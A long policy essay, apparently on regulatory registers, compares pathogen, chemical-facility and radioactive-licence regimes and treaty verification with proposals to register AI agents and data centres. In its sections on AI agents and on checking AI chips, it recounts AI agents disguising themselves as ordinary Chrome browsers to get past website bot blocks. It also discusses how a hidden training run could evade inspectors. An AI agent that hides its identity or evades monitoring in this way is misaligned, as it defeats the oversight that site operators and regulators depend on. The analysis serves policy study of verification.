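In 2024, 141 of the Federal Select Agent Program's 196 inspections were verification visits, which concentrate on the parts of a registration where problems are most likely. Two laboratories were following supervised correction plans that year, one of them since 2020. The one laboratory that officials referred for a possible fine had broken the rules on inventories and records. According to the program, officials have referred between zero and seven laboratories a year since 2015. Its annual report doesn't count the smaller faults that laboratories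 fixed after inspections, so readers can't tell how many laboratories broke a rule.

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) counts 727 reports of theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010. None was of a theft, and 88 were of losses. In 3,412 transfers between laboratories, officials confirmed one loss. Stephen Morse writes as an insider, since he worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls in 1996.

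The lost package held a fungus, *Coccidioides immitis*, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping centre had destroyed it by mistake, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). Eleven laboratory workers caught infections over the seven years, but none died or infected anyone else. The rate was 1.6 infections a year for every 10,000 people with access, compared with 15.9 to 22.3 cases of work-related illness per 10,000 workers elsewhere in scientific research. The comparison somewhat favours the laboratories, because the figures for other research presumably include every illness that work can cause.

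These numbers are only as reliable as the reporting, which was poor at first. Laboratories sent 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010, and the CDC staff who compiled the figures attributed the rise to better guidance and training. If 269 mishaps occurred every year, laboratories reported fewer than two in five of them over the period.

Several years later, the CDC was still worried that organisations were not reporting incidents. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered organisations reported no theft, loss or release, and the CDC asked the health department's inspector general to find out why. HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) covers 21 of them. Fourteen had reported something since joining the program. The other seven said they had never had anything to report, and inspectors had never cited them for hiding an incident. Their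 clean records are believable because they were also smaller, with an average of three laboratories compared with nine for the fourteen.

This was a weak test, though, because the inspector general's staff relied on a survey and didn't verify the answers. An organisation with something to hide was unlikely to admit it to the office that can fine it. Eight of the 21 organisations said that fear of the consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation, could discourage reporting.

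In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that usually spreads from livestock, and the university didn't tell the CDC. The infection came to light the next year because the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked for the university's records. The CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents, and the university paid $1 million in 2008. Registration allowed the CDC to punish the university, but the CDC learned of the infection from outsiders who had read the records.

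In 2024, officials granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI's background check barred 18 applicants. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had a serious criminal conviction. They seem to be ordinary job applicants with a disqualifying past, and nothing suggests that any of them planned an attack. Either few plotters try to get work in these laboratories, or the check doesn't identify them.

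Most accidents with select agents now happen at unregistered laboratories that are obeying the law. Of the 945 people who got medical checks or treatment after releases in 2024, 876 were at unregistered laboratories. A hospital technician who opens a dish from a feverish patient may not know it holds *Brucella* until a test comes back, and so may not have worn the right mask. The hospital then reports the exposure, as the law requires. A register of people who plan to work with dangerous pathogens cannot list people who encounter them unexpectedly. This gap is tolerable only because the duty to report covers more laboratories than the duty to register.

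### Forgotten vials

Other laboratories break the law without knowing it. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a proposed rule from the USDA's animal and plant health service, counts at least 100 reports since 2003 of someone holding a select agent without a registration or exemption that covered it. That is about five a year. Some holders had no registration at all, and others were registered but not for the agent they found.

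Many of the samples came from the studies of researchers who had left, and nobody had taken charge of their freezers. Some labels used outdated pathogen names, so searching the inventory for the modern name would have missed them. Some samples had sat untouched since decades before the rules existed. In 2014, for example, staff clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

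All of these holders came forward themselves, so the figure leaves out anyone who found a vial and quietly burned it, or who wanted to keep it. It is still evidence that careless laboratories can stay off the register for decades. Coming forward carries a risk, because the penalties for unregistered possession can apply even when the holder inherited the freezer. Until recently there was no proper form for reporting discoveries, and holders often used the one for thefts, losses and releases. APHIS proposed a separate form for discoveries.

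Companies that use AI agents will probably have the same trouble. For example, an employee might set up an AI agent to pay suppliers and then leave, while the agent keeps paying them under a shared password. If the law makes every unregistered agent an offence, the company's safest course on finding this one may be to delete it and its logs. A rule that lets companies report such agents without punishment would have few drawbacks and would lead to more reports.

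### Reedley and Las Vegas

People who think registers miss the dangerous cases often point to Reedley, California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the city's building code, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Newsweek reports that she found laboratory equipment, medical freezers, mice, and people in lab coats inside. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says there were 1,000 genetically modified mice.

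In mid-2022, a customer who had sued Universal Meditech got a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno, which found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name. KVPR (2023) reported that Fresno County's health department had neither company on its list of licensed laboratories.

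CDC staff identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, dengue virus, and the microbes that cause tuberculosis and malaria. None of these is a select agent. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not one either, although the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak is. Zhu did not need federal select agent registration to keep any of the agents that CDC staff identified.

It is less certain whether the warehouse also held something on the list. According to The Federalist (2023), a conservative magazine, the CDC concluded that it didn't, but relied on the labels and tested nothing. Thousands of vials had coded or unclear labels, or none. City workers later found a freezer labelled "Ebola", a virus in Tier 1. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that CDC staff had missed this freezer and, when told about it, saw no need to test the contents before workers destroyed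 them.

The label doesn't prove that the freezer held Ebola virus, since a company that kept pathogens in soda bottles may well have mislabelled a freezer. But officials relied on labels to rule out select agents, so they had a poor reason to ignore the one label that named a select agent. Nobody identified a select agent at Reedley, but it is no longer possible to rule out that one was there.

The CDC told Newsweek that it could not investigate or seize samples on its own authority. The committee replied that the city's request and a court order gave the CDC all the power it needed. The county eventually closed the building under state public health rules. Its order cited infectious agents, breaches of the city's building and fire codes, and failing refrigeration (Fresno County, 2023). The city of Fresno and the county have since passed ordinances on private laboratories that handle infectious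 material, according to Rep. Jim Costa's office.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts of fraud, distributing faulty medical devices and lying to federal regulators. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that, according to city manager Nicole Zieba, none of the charges concerned the biological material. Prosecutors say that federal investigators traced the pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests and found no risk to people. Prosecutors could hardly have charged Zhu with unregistered possession, because nobody had shown that any of the pathogens was listed. Zhu asked for a new trial, and in October the court scheduled sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

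Officials found the second laboratory in early 2026, in a Las Vegas house owned by Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that several visitors had become "deathly ill" before officials searched the house. The officials found refrigerators with vials of unknown liquid and sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal laboratory. In March the FBI announced that poor storage had badly degraded many of the materials, which limited its ability to identify them with certainty. So the FBI has not publicly identified a select agent in Las Vegas either.

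Both cases are weaker evidence against registers than they first appear. As far as anyone can show, Zhu didn't evade a duty to register, because the duty didn't cover what officials identified. Sam Howell, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says that Zhu's associates bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers. Howell wants buyers of dangerous pathogens that aren't on the list to identify themselves too. That would have created a record of Zhu's company, though possibly under a false name, since Zhu gave one to federal investigators.

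Suppliers may also be the reason the named pathogens were all unlisted. A supplier can send HIV to a business that looks respectable, but it needs approval to send plague and can send it only to a registered laboratory. Even in 1995, when anyone could buy plague bacteria, the supplier's staff raised the alarm. According to Morse, they became suspicious when the buyer rang to complain about a late delivery and described the planned experiments.

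Federal police have to tell the Select Agent Program when they seize a select agent. They reported three seizures in 2015 and none from 2016 to 2024. The low count is mildly reassuring, but police would not find many hidden laboratories if they relied on chance leads such as a garden hose or a sick house guest.

### West, Texas

The chemical register missed an important site. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required any site with more than a set amount of certain chemicals to file an online questionnaire about them. Officials used the answers to identify high-risk sites, which then needed an approved security plan.

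The West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. The company never filed with the Department of Homeland Security, and the plant was not on the department's list. On 17 April 2013 a fire at the plant set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them volunteers who had gone to fight the fire. A congressman on the committee that oversaw the department said officials there hadn't known the plant existed until it blew up.

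The company had told the Texas health department that it held about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the level at which it had to tell Homeland Security. It had also filed a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency for another chemical, ammonia, but no one had compared the agencies' lists.

Officials then started matching Homeland Security's list against lists that the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments kept under other laws, and wrote to sites that seemed to be missing. In 2014 Congress told the department to work with other agencies, trade associations and unions to find more. This is a cheap and sensible way to search, but it finds only companies that have disclosed their materials to some other office. It would have found West Fertilizer but not Zhu's warehouse, which appeared to be empty.

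Being on the CFATS list might not have saved the town. CFATS inspectors looked for weaknesses that a thief or attacker could use, whereas the main danger at West was tons of fertiliser in a wooden building near houses and schools. Still, any inspector who visited might have noticed that danger.

Congress let the program's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The program covered around 3,200 high-risk sites at the time. Since then the department has been unable to inspect sites, check their staff against the terrorist watch list, or make companies report their chemicals. It can only offer advice to sites that want it. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the authority.

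The chemical industry's main trade association lobbied to restore the program. Companies that had already paid for fences and cameras had little to gain from letting rivals skip them. Large AI developers may support registration for the same reason once they have complied, so their support is weak evidence that a register works.

### AI agents that pass for people

An unregistered AI agent is harder to spot than an unregistered laboratory. A laboratory needs a building, and people can notice signs such as a hose sticking out of it, while an agent visiting a website can pass for an ordinary customer.

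Few measurements exist of how many AI agents identify themselves to websites. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which university researchers documented 30 prominent AI agents, found that only about a quarter published the details a website needs to recognise them reliably. Several presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Because the index counts products rather than visits, it can't show what share of the AI agents visiting a shop's website identify themselves. Its figures are also about a year old, and signed requests of the kind that Meunier and Major designed have spread since.

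Cloudflare ran a more direct test in August 2025. It registered new domains that no search engine listed and posted instructions on the sites forbidding all bots. It then asked Perplexity, an AI search company, questions about the sites and got detailed answers. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared bots, software posing as Chrome on a Mac visited the sites from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's declared software made 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network, and the disguised software another 3 to 6 million.

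By that estimate, between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests were disguised. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another firm's traffic for Perplexity's, and that software which fetches a page because a user has just asked for it isn't a crawler. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Amazon made a similar accusation in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent logged in to customers' accounts while posing as a person using Chrome, and that Perplexity had changed the software to evade a block. Perplexity answered that an AI agent acting for a customer has the customer's own permissions and doesn't have to identify itself. It also accused Amazon of acting to protect its advertising income, since an AI agent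 doesn't look at adverts.

The parties in these disputes were identifiable, not anonymous criminals. Perplexity is a well-known company, and Amazon had no trouble finding out whom to sue. If the accusations are right, Perplexity avoided labeling its software because websites turn away software that identifies itself. The journalists who disguised their crawlers as Firefox to study Amazon's search results did so for the same reason.

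A laboratory that registers gains the right to buy plague bacteria, and one that doesn't risks prison. An AI agent that identifies itself often gains nothing and gets blocked. As long as that is true, respectable operators will disguise their agents, which makes criminals' agents harder to spot. Warner's bill would remove some of this incentive by giving registered providers a right of access to the largest platforms. A register without that right would probably lead to more of the unidentified visits that Cloudflare and Amazon complained about.

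For frontier developers, the West explosion is the better comparison, because other offices and companies already have records of anyone who needs a large data centre. An official could find an unregistered developer by checking New York's list against the customers of the large data-centre operators, just as a check of the Texas health department's files would have found West Fertilizer. No comparable records exist for AI agents, which anyone can run on a rented server for a few dollars.

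### How to find out who is missing

A list of 230 laboratories would look the same whether the country had no secret collections of plague or fifty. States have also left chemical weapons out of their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The only way to find out how much a register is missing is to search for unregistered holdings by some other means.

If the CDC had tested the unlabelled vials and the contents of the freezer labelled "Ebola" at the Reedley lab, we would know whether the Select Agent Program had missed a select agent or had merely left HIV and tuberculosis to other laws. A rule that officials must test suspicious samples before anyone destroys them would prevent the same uncertainty next time.

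An independent body such as NIST could repeat Cloudflare's experiment with AI agents from many companies. Its staff would send each agent to websites they control at known times and record how it identified itself. Within a few weeks they would have measured what share of well-known AI agents identify themselves, which nobody now knows with any confidence. Repeating the test each year would show whether a law or a standard was changing that share.

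That experiment would still leave out the fraudsters, who don't offer their software for testing. To learn about them, a payment company could require identifiers from AI agents at half of its online shops, chosen at random, and compare the losses after six months. Supporters of registration would expect lower losses at the shops that required identifiers, while opponents would expect little difference because fraudsters would lie or use a straw principal. Some fraudsters would move to the other shops, so the company would also have to check whether total losses had fallen.

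## What states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention and what they leave out

If a company stays off a national register, its government can search the premises and prosecute the owner, but nobody has that power over a government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each country reports on itself and OPCW inspectors check the report. An international register of frontier models or AI data centres would probably have to work much the same way.

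### The weapons that countries admitted to

Inspection has worked well for the weapons that countries declared. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. They had destroyed all of them by 7 July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile. Fourteen countries also declared 97 production facilities, and have since destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

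Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of that tonnage. Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of their stocks, which were old and expensive to guard. The record is therefore good evidence that inspectors can confirm destruction when a country wants to be rid of its weapons, but much weaker evidence about countries that want to keep them.

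Members have declared more than 4,000 industrial sites that inspectors may visit. The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, or about 170 a year. At that pace, visiting every site once would take more than 20 years. Because inspectors return to the most sensitive plants more often than that, an ordinary factory will probably go decades without a visit.

Countries must declare each year's industrial activity by 31 March of the next year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 of the 193 members as on time with their 2025 declarations, compared with 76 for 2024. Another 25 sent their 2024 declarations late, Kuwait by almost a year. The remaining 92 had sent nothing for 2024 by March 2026. Most of them probably have no relevant factories, but the list doesn't separate those countries from the ones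 that failed to declare.

Sudan filed on time for 2024, declaring no relevant activity. The United States says that Sudan's government used chemical weapons that year, which Sudan denies. The filing doesn't help settle the dispute, because the annual form covers industry, not weapons.

### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Syria's government blamed rebels. But it agreed to join the convention and hand over its chemical weapons to avert American air strikes, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) recounts.

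The Associated Press (2026) reported that Syria's declaration covered 26 locations. Inspectors verified the destruction of 27 production facilities and more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which left the country by ship during a civil war. By January 2016 they had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon Syria had declared, and by 2018 the destruction of the last factories.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was wrong, and inspectors suspected this from 2014. An OPCW team checked it against interviews, samples and documents, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times. The team recorded 26 problems, of which Syria resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical weapons.

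Meanwhile Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare any remaining weapons and resolve the other problems. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights, which doesn't seem to have changed anything either.

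President Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, reports over 100 further locations that may have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Syria had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of them. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The new government handed over 37 boxes of documents.

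Even with a friendly government, the inspectors lost some of the evidence. In August 2025, experts from Assad's weapons programme told them of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The base wasn't safe to visit, so the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to guard the cylinders until it was. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the cylinders were gone when the team arrived on 27 January. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. The inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

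The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the find a "momentous discovery". In June, Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

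In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 of the aerial bombs. Nakamitsu told the Security Council in September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations (2026), *The situation in the Middle East*). The finds have continued. On 24 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a team had identified suspected production or weapons equipment earlier that month (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Two days later Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

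Russia, Assad's old ally, has long accused the OPCW of dragging out the case to put pressure on Syria. In September, nearly four months after inspectors found the bombs, its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, was still referring to "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). He has a better case when he asks for clear evidence. The 42 bombs were empty, the OPCW hasn't reported a large stock of filled weapons, and nobody yet knows how much poison Syria kept back.

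For ten years, inspectors correctly judged Syria's chemical weapons declaration to be false, but the government only amended it. The inspectors could not enter the sites the old government had left out until a new one took power.

### Libya and Russia

Libya left part of its chemical arsenal out of its declaration, though it had looked like a model case. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes voluntarily, and in 2004 Libya joined the convention and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which OPCW inspectors examined. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government found and declared more mustard agent and several hundred munitions filled with it. Inspectors had visited the declared stock for seven years without finding the undeclared weapons.

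Smaller amounts are even harder to find. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed every chemical weapon it had declared. Six months later Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. The Salisbury attackers carried their poison in a perfume bottle, which no system of declarations is likely to find.

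### The inspection that nobody has requested

The treaty's negotiators expected some countries to lie, so they let any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW practises them.

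Governments rarely explain why they didn't demand an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A government that suspects a particular building usually learned about it from spies or satellites, and naming the building would reveal how much it knows. It also risks embarrassment if nothing is found. The accused country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the perimeter, which is long enough to move a truckload of cylinders. A country that is cheating could then cite the result as evidence of compliance. The accused country can also demand an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory that the accuser would rather keep private.

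Members had less need for challenge inspections in Syria, because a special Executive Council decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit other sites that a member named. That power did not uncover Syria's undeclared weapons either. The difficulty of knowing which sites to inspect may be a bigger problem than the failure to use challenge inspections.

Elsewhere the OPCW mostly works by invitation. It has sent three technical assistance teams to Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, and their samples confirmed the presence of riot-control gas on the battlefield, where the treaty forbids its use as a weapon. Such a visit can show that someone used a chemical, but the inspectors never see the accused country's stores. On Sudan, the Director-General said in March that the OPCW's staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative", and that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request.

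### Could inspectors check a list of models or data centres?

OPCW inspectors could check declarations because chemical weapons are physical. More than a thousand tonnes of chemicals need tanks, lorries and guards, and burning destroys them permanently. A frontier model is a file, so if a country deleted one in front of inspectors, they couldn't know whether somebody had kept a copy. An international list of models would therefore depend on the honesty of whoever filled it in, except for models on public sale, which anyone can see.

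Data centres are much easier to check, because the largest ones use as much electricity as a city and their cooling equipment is visible from space. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) assesses ten ways to detect forbidden training or hidden data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and inspections of chip factories.

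A data centre is more like a chemical plant than a bunker of nerve gas. It is legal, and it looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so an inspector has to find out what the owner has been using it for.

#### A number to start from

Inspectors also need something to compare a first declaration with. In Syria they had little except the government's own figures, and those were false.

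Inspectors would have a better starting point for checking declarations of AI chips than they had for sarin in Syria, where no one outside the government had sales records. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, and even fewer manufacture them. If sales records showed that buyers in one country had received 500,000 advanced chips, and the country declared data centres that held 420,000, inspectors would know to ask where the other 80,000 were.

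Broken, resold and smuggled chips would make the count less accurate. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, would also have to open its factories' records, and a government planning to cheat would start there. The longer countries wait, the more uncounted chips there will be.

#### Samples

Chemicals leave traces for years, as the barrels in the Syrian soil did, but a finished calculation leaves almost none. An operator could wipe a data centre's records in far less than 108 hours.

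In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip periodically store a short fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of each training run, including the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner which run they came from. They would then repeat a small part of that run to check that the records were real.

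Random checks of this kind can detect cheating from a small sample. If an owner secretly uses 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.9^50, or 0.5%. This works only if the fingerprints are hard to fake, and the owner has the chips on site all year to try.

The calculation also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. If the forbidden run is in an undeclared building, they could examine every chip at the declared site and find nothing. In Syria, inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared factory while undeclared bombs lay elsewhere. So sampling can't replace a good count of chips, because inspectors need the count to know whether there is another building to look for.

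*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent verification methods. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, while others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Whistleblowers may deserve more attention than they usually get, since people from Assad's own programme told inspectors about the cylinders near Aleppo. But they did so only after Assad had gone, and a whistleblower scheme would have to persuade people to accuse a government that was still in power.

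#### Inspectors on the payroll

When Assad fell, the OPCW already had trained inspectors, a network of approved laboratories and eleven years of files on Syria. Its Director-General was in Damascus two months later. If members had needed to negotiate these arrangements from scratch, scrapyards would have had much longer to destroy evidence.

AI has no equivalent of the Convention's inspectorate. Several governments run institutes that test models, usually by agreement with the developer, but none has a treaty right to enter a data centre abroad. Setting up an inspectorate would take money and political agreement more than new science. Persuading developers to admit inspectors would be harder, because they guard their models closely and would worry about inspectors from rival countries. Shavit's fingerprints are meant to help because inspectors could check them without taking a copy of the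 model.

An AI treaty could also avoid the weakness of challenge inspections by making some inspections automatic. If the gap between chips sold and chips declared exceeded an agreed size, inspectors would visit without any government having to make an accusation or reveal its sources. Countries might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause, but inspections that a government must request could easily go unused, as challenge inspections have.

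An international register of large AI computing sites therefore looks feasible if countries agree to count chips, but a register of models doesn't look checkable at all.

### Trials that don't need a treaty

A government that isn't hiding any data centres could test the first half of that claim now by collecting a confidential list of every large one in the country. A separate team would try to produce the same list using only satellite images, electricity data and chip sales. If the team missed one large site in ten, inspectors could expect to miss more in a country that was hiding some.

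To test Shavit's method, a data-centre owner could hide a training run among ordinary work in some months but not others, and outside inspectors would have to identify those months. Twenty rounds would give a rough idea of how often they catch a hidden run and how often they accuse an innocent owner. The rate of false accusations matters as much as the detection rate, because a false accusation between two nuclear powers could be worse than a missed model.

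The idea would be damaged most if developers learned to train equally good models across hundreds of small sites, each no bigger than an ordinary office's server room, instead of in big data centres. Satellites and power bills would then no longer be much use. Developers now train their largest models in big data centres partly because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Anyone can watch for a change by tracking how far the most capable model trained over ordinary internet connections lags behind the best model overall.

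## Whether entries can be trusted and used to trace harm

Unlike the OPCW's inspectors, a national regulator can visit applicants before registering them and reject any that don't exist. American regulators have not always made these visits, and undercover investigators have obtained real licences for companies that existed only on paper.

### Plague by fax

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris of Lancaster, Ohio, bought plague bacteria by mail order. He had trained in microbiology and had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. The supplier, the American Type Culture Collection, told him that only an established laboratory could open an account. According to Morse, Harris faxed back false information on a fake letterhead, giving his home address as the laboratory's. The supplier approved the account, took his order by phone and shipped three vials four days later.

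Harris's impatient call made the supplier's staff suspicious, so they contacted the CDC. CDC staff spoke to Harris and found out that the laboratory was in his house. Word reached the police through the state and city health departments, and officers found the vials, still unopened, in the glove compartment of his car.

The supplier had a sensible rule but checked compliance using a document the buyer had made. A conversation with Harris revealed what he had concealed in his fax. Regulators must now approve each shipment, so a dishonest buyer would have to fool them instead.

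### GAO's invented companies

Investigators have tested how hard that is with radioactive material, which hospitals, builders and oil companies use under licence. A terrorist could put it in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. Regulators rank dangerous quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 3, which can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences in some states, and state regulators issue them in the rest.

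The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has run three undercover tests. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), which is Senate testimony, describes the earliest. GAO staff incorporated two companies that did no business. One applied to the NRC, which mailed a licence four weeks later without visiting. The other applied to a state regulator, whose examiner said she would inspect the office and storage before deciding. There was no office, so GAO withdrew the application.

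GAO staff then altered the NRC licence so that it appeared to allow unlimited purchases. Two suppliers agreed to sell machines that together held a category 3 quantity, and one offered a discount for buying more. A representative of one supplier said his company didn't check licences with the NRC. GAO didn't go through with the purchases.

The NRC suspended licensing while it worked out what to fix, and gave examiners new criteria for deciding when to meet an applicant. It also stopped assuming applicants were telling the truth, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

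In a test described in *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO invented three companies and rented empty premises for each, without trying to make them look like working businesses. Officials visited all three, and the visits led them to withhold a licence from two. The official who visited the third accepted GAO's assurances and issued a licence. GAO used that licence and an altered copy of it to get two suppliers to commit to selling amounts that together reached category 2.

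The state that issued the licence revoked it and warned the suppliers, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The NRC ran training sessions and wrote to state regulators, reminding them not to presume that applicants were acting in good faith. At least one examiner was apparently still making that presumption eight years after the NRC had dropped it. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

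In 2022 GAO forged licences instead of applying to regulators for them. Its shell companies used the forgeries to buy category 3 material from two suppliers. The investigators refused the shipments at delivery so that the material would be returned safely (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*, 2022). The NRC had reminded licence holders of their duty to verify a buyer's licence, but it refused to issue an emergency rule, saying that one could disrupt medical and industrial uses.

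In the two tests that involved applications, two of GAO's five invented companies got licences. Three of the four companies that faced a visit failed, and the one that nobody proposed to visit succeeded. All five suppliers that GAO describes receiving an altered or forged licence accepted it. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a visit by a sceptical official catches most invented companies and that a paper licence stops almost no fraudulent buyers.

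### Asking the issuer

Before selling a category 1 or 2 quantity of radioactive material, a supplier must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, directly or through an online system. For category 3, the supplier may rely on other evidence, such as the buyer's written certification, as GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) explains. GAO has asked the NRC since 2016 to extend the stricter rule to category 3.

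That rule would probably have exposed the forged and altered licences, because they wouldn't have matched the regulator's records, but it wouldn't have exposed the two genuine licences that regulators issued to invented companies. Checking with the issuer confirms only that the issuer made the entry, so somebody still has to verify that the entry is true.

NRC staff drafted the rule, but it went no further after the commissioners split 2–2 in March 2024 on whether to propose it. Caputo objected in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112* that the rule would affect more than 4,000 licence holders at a net cost of $23.1 million, with no measured gain in safety. Caputo called GAO's findings isolated and found only one reported event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. Wright (2024) also voted against the rule, seeing no evidence of a threat that would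 justify it.

GAO replies that the NRC's calculation omits the benefits. Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a dirty bomb with a category 1 or 3 quantity could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in losses, mostly from evacuation, clean-up and lost business. At that level of loss, a $23.1 million rule would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such attack by a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate may be too high, but a 2019 accident in Seattle makes it more plausible. A contractor released an amount of caesium too small even for category 3, and the damage cost $156 million.

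Caputo's count of reported events is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a supplier that accepts a forged licence records an ordinary sale and has nothing to report. The NRC would not have learned of GAO's 2022 purchases from the suppliers' files.

According to GAO, a bill in Congress that would require the check had not advanced a year after its introduction in February 2025. Meanwhile, the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), proposed in April, would no longer require holders of category 2 material to confirm every week that it is still there. The NRC argues that many of these sources are in daily use, so staff would notice if one disappeared. The proposal would not change the licence check for the two upper categories.

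In May the NRC (2026) proposed letting users of portable gauges and some other devices register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence. That would be close to self-attestation. GAO's invented company seems to have asked for much the same kind of machine in 2007. A single gauge holds little material, so a light check on each buyer may be reasonable, but a buyer could still collect many gauges. The NRC estimates that the whole package of changes, including this one, would save about $3 million.

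### The anthrax letters

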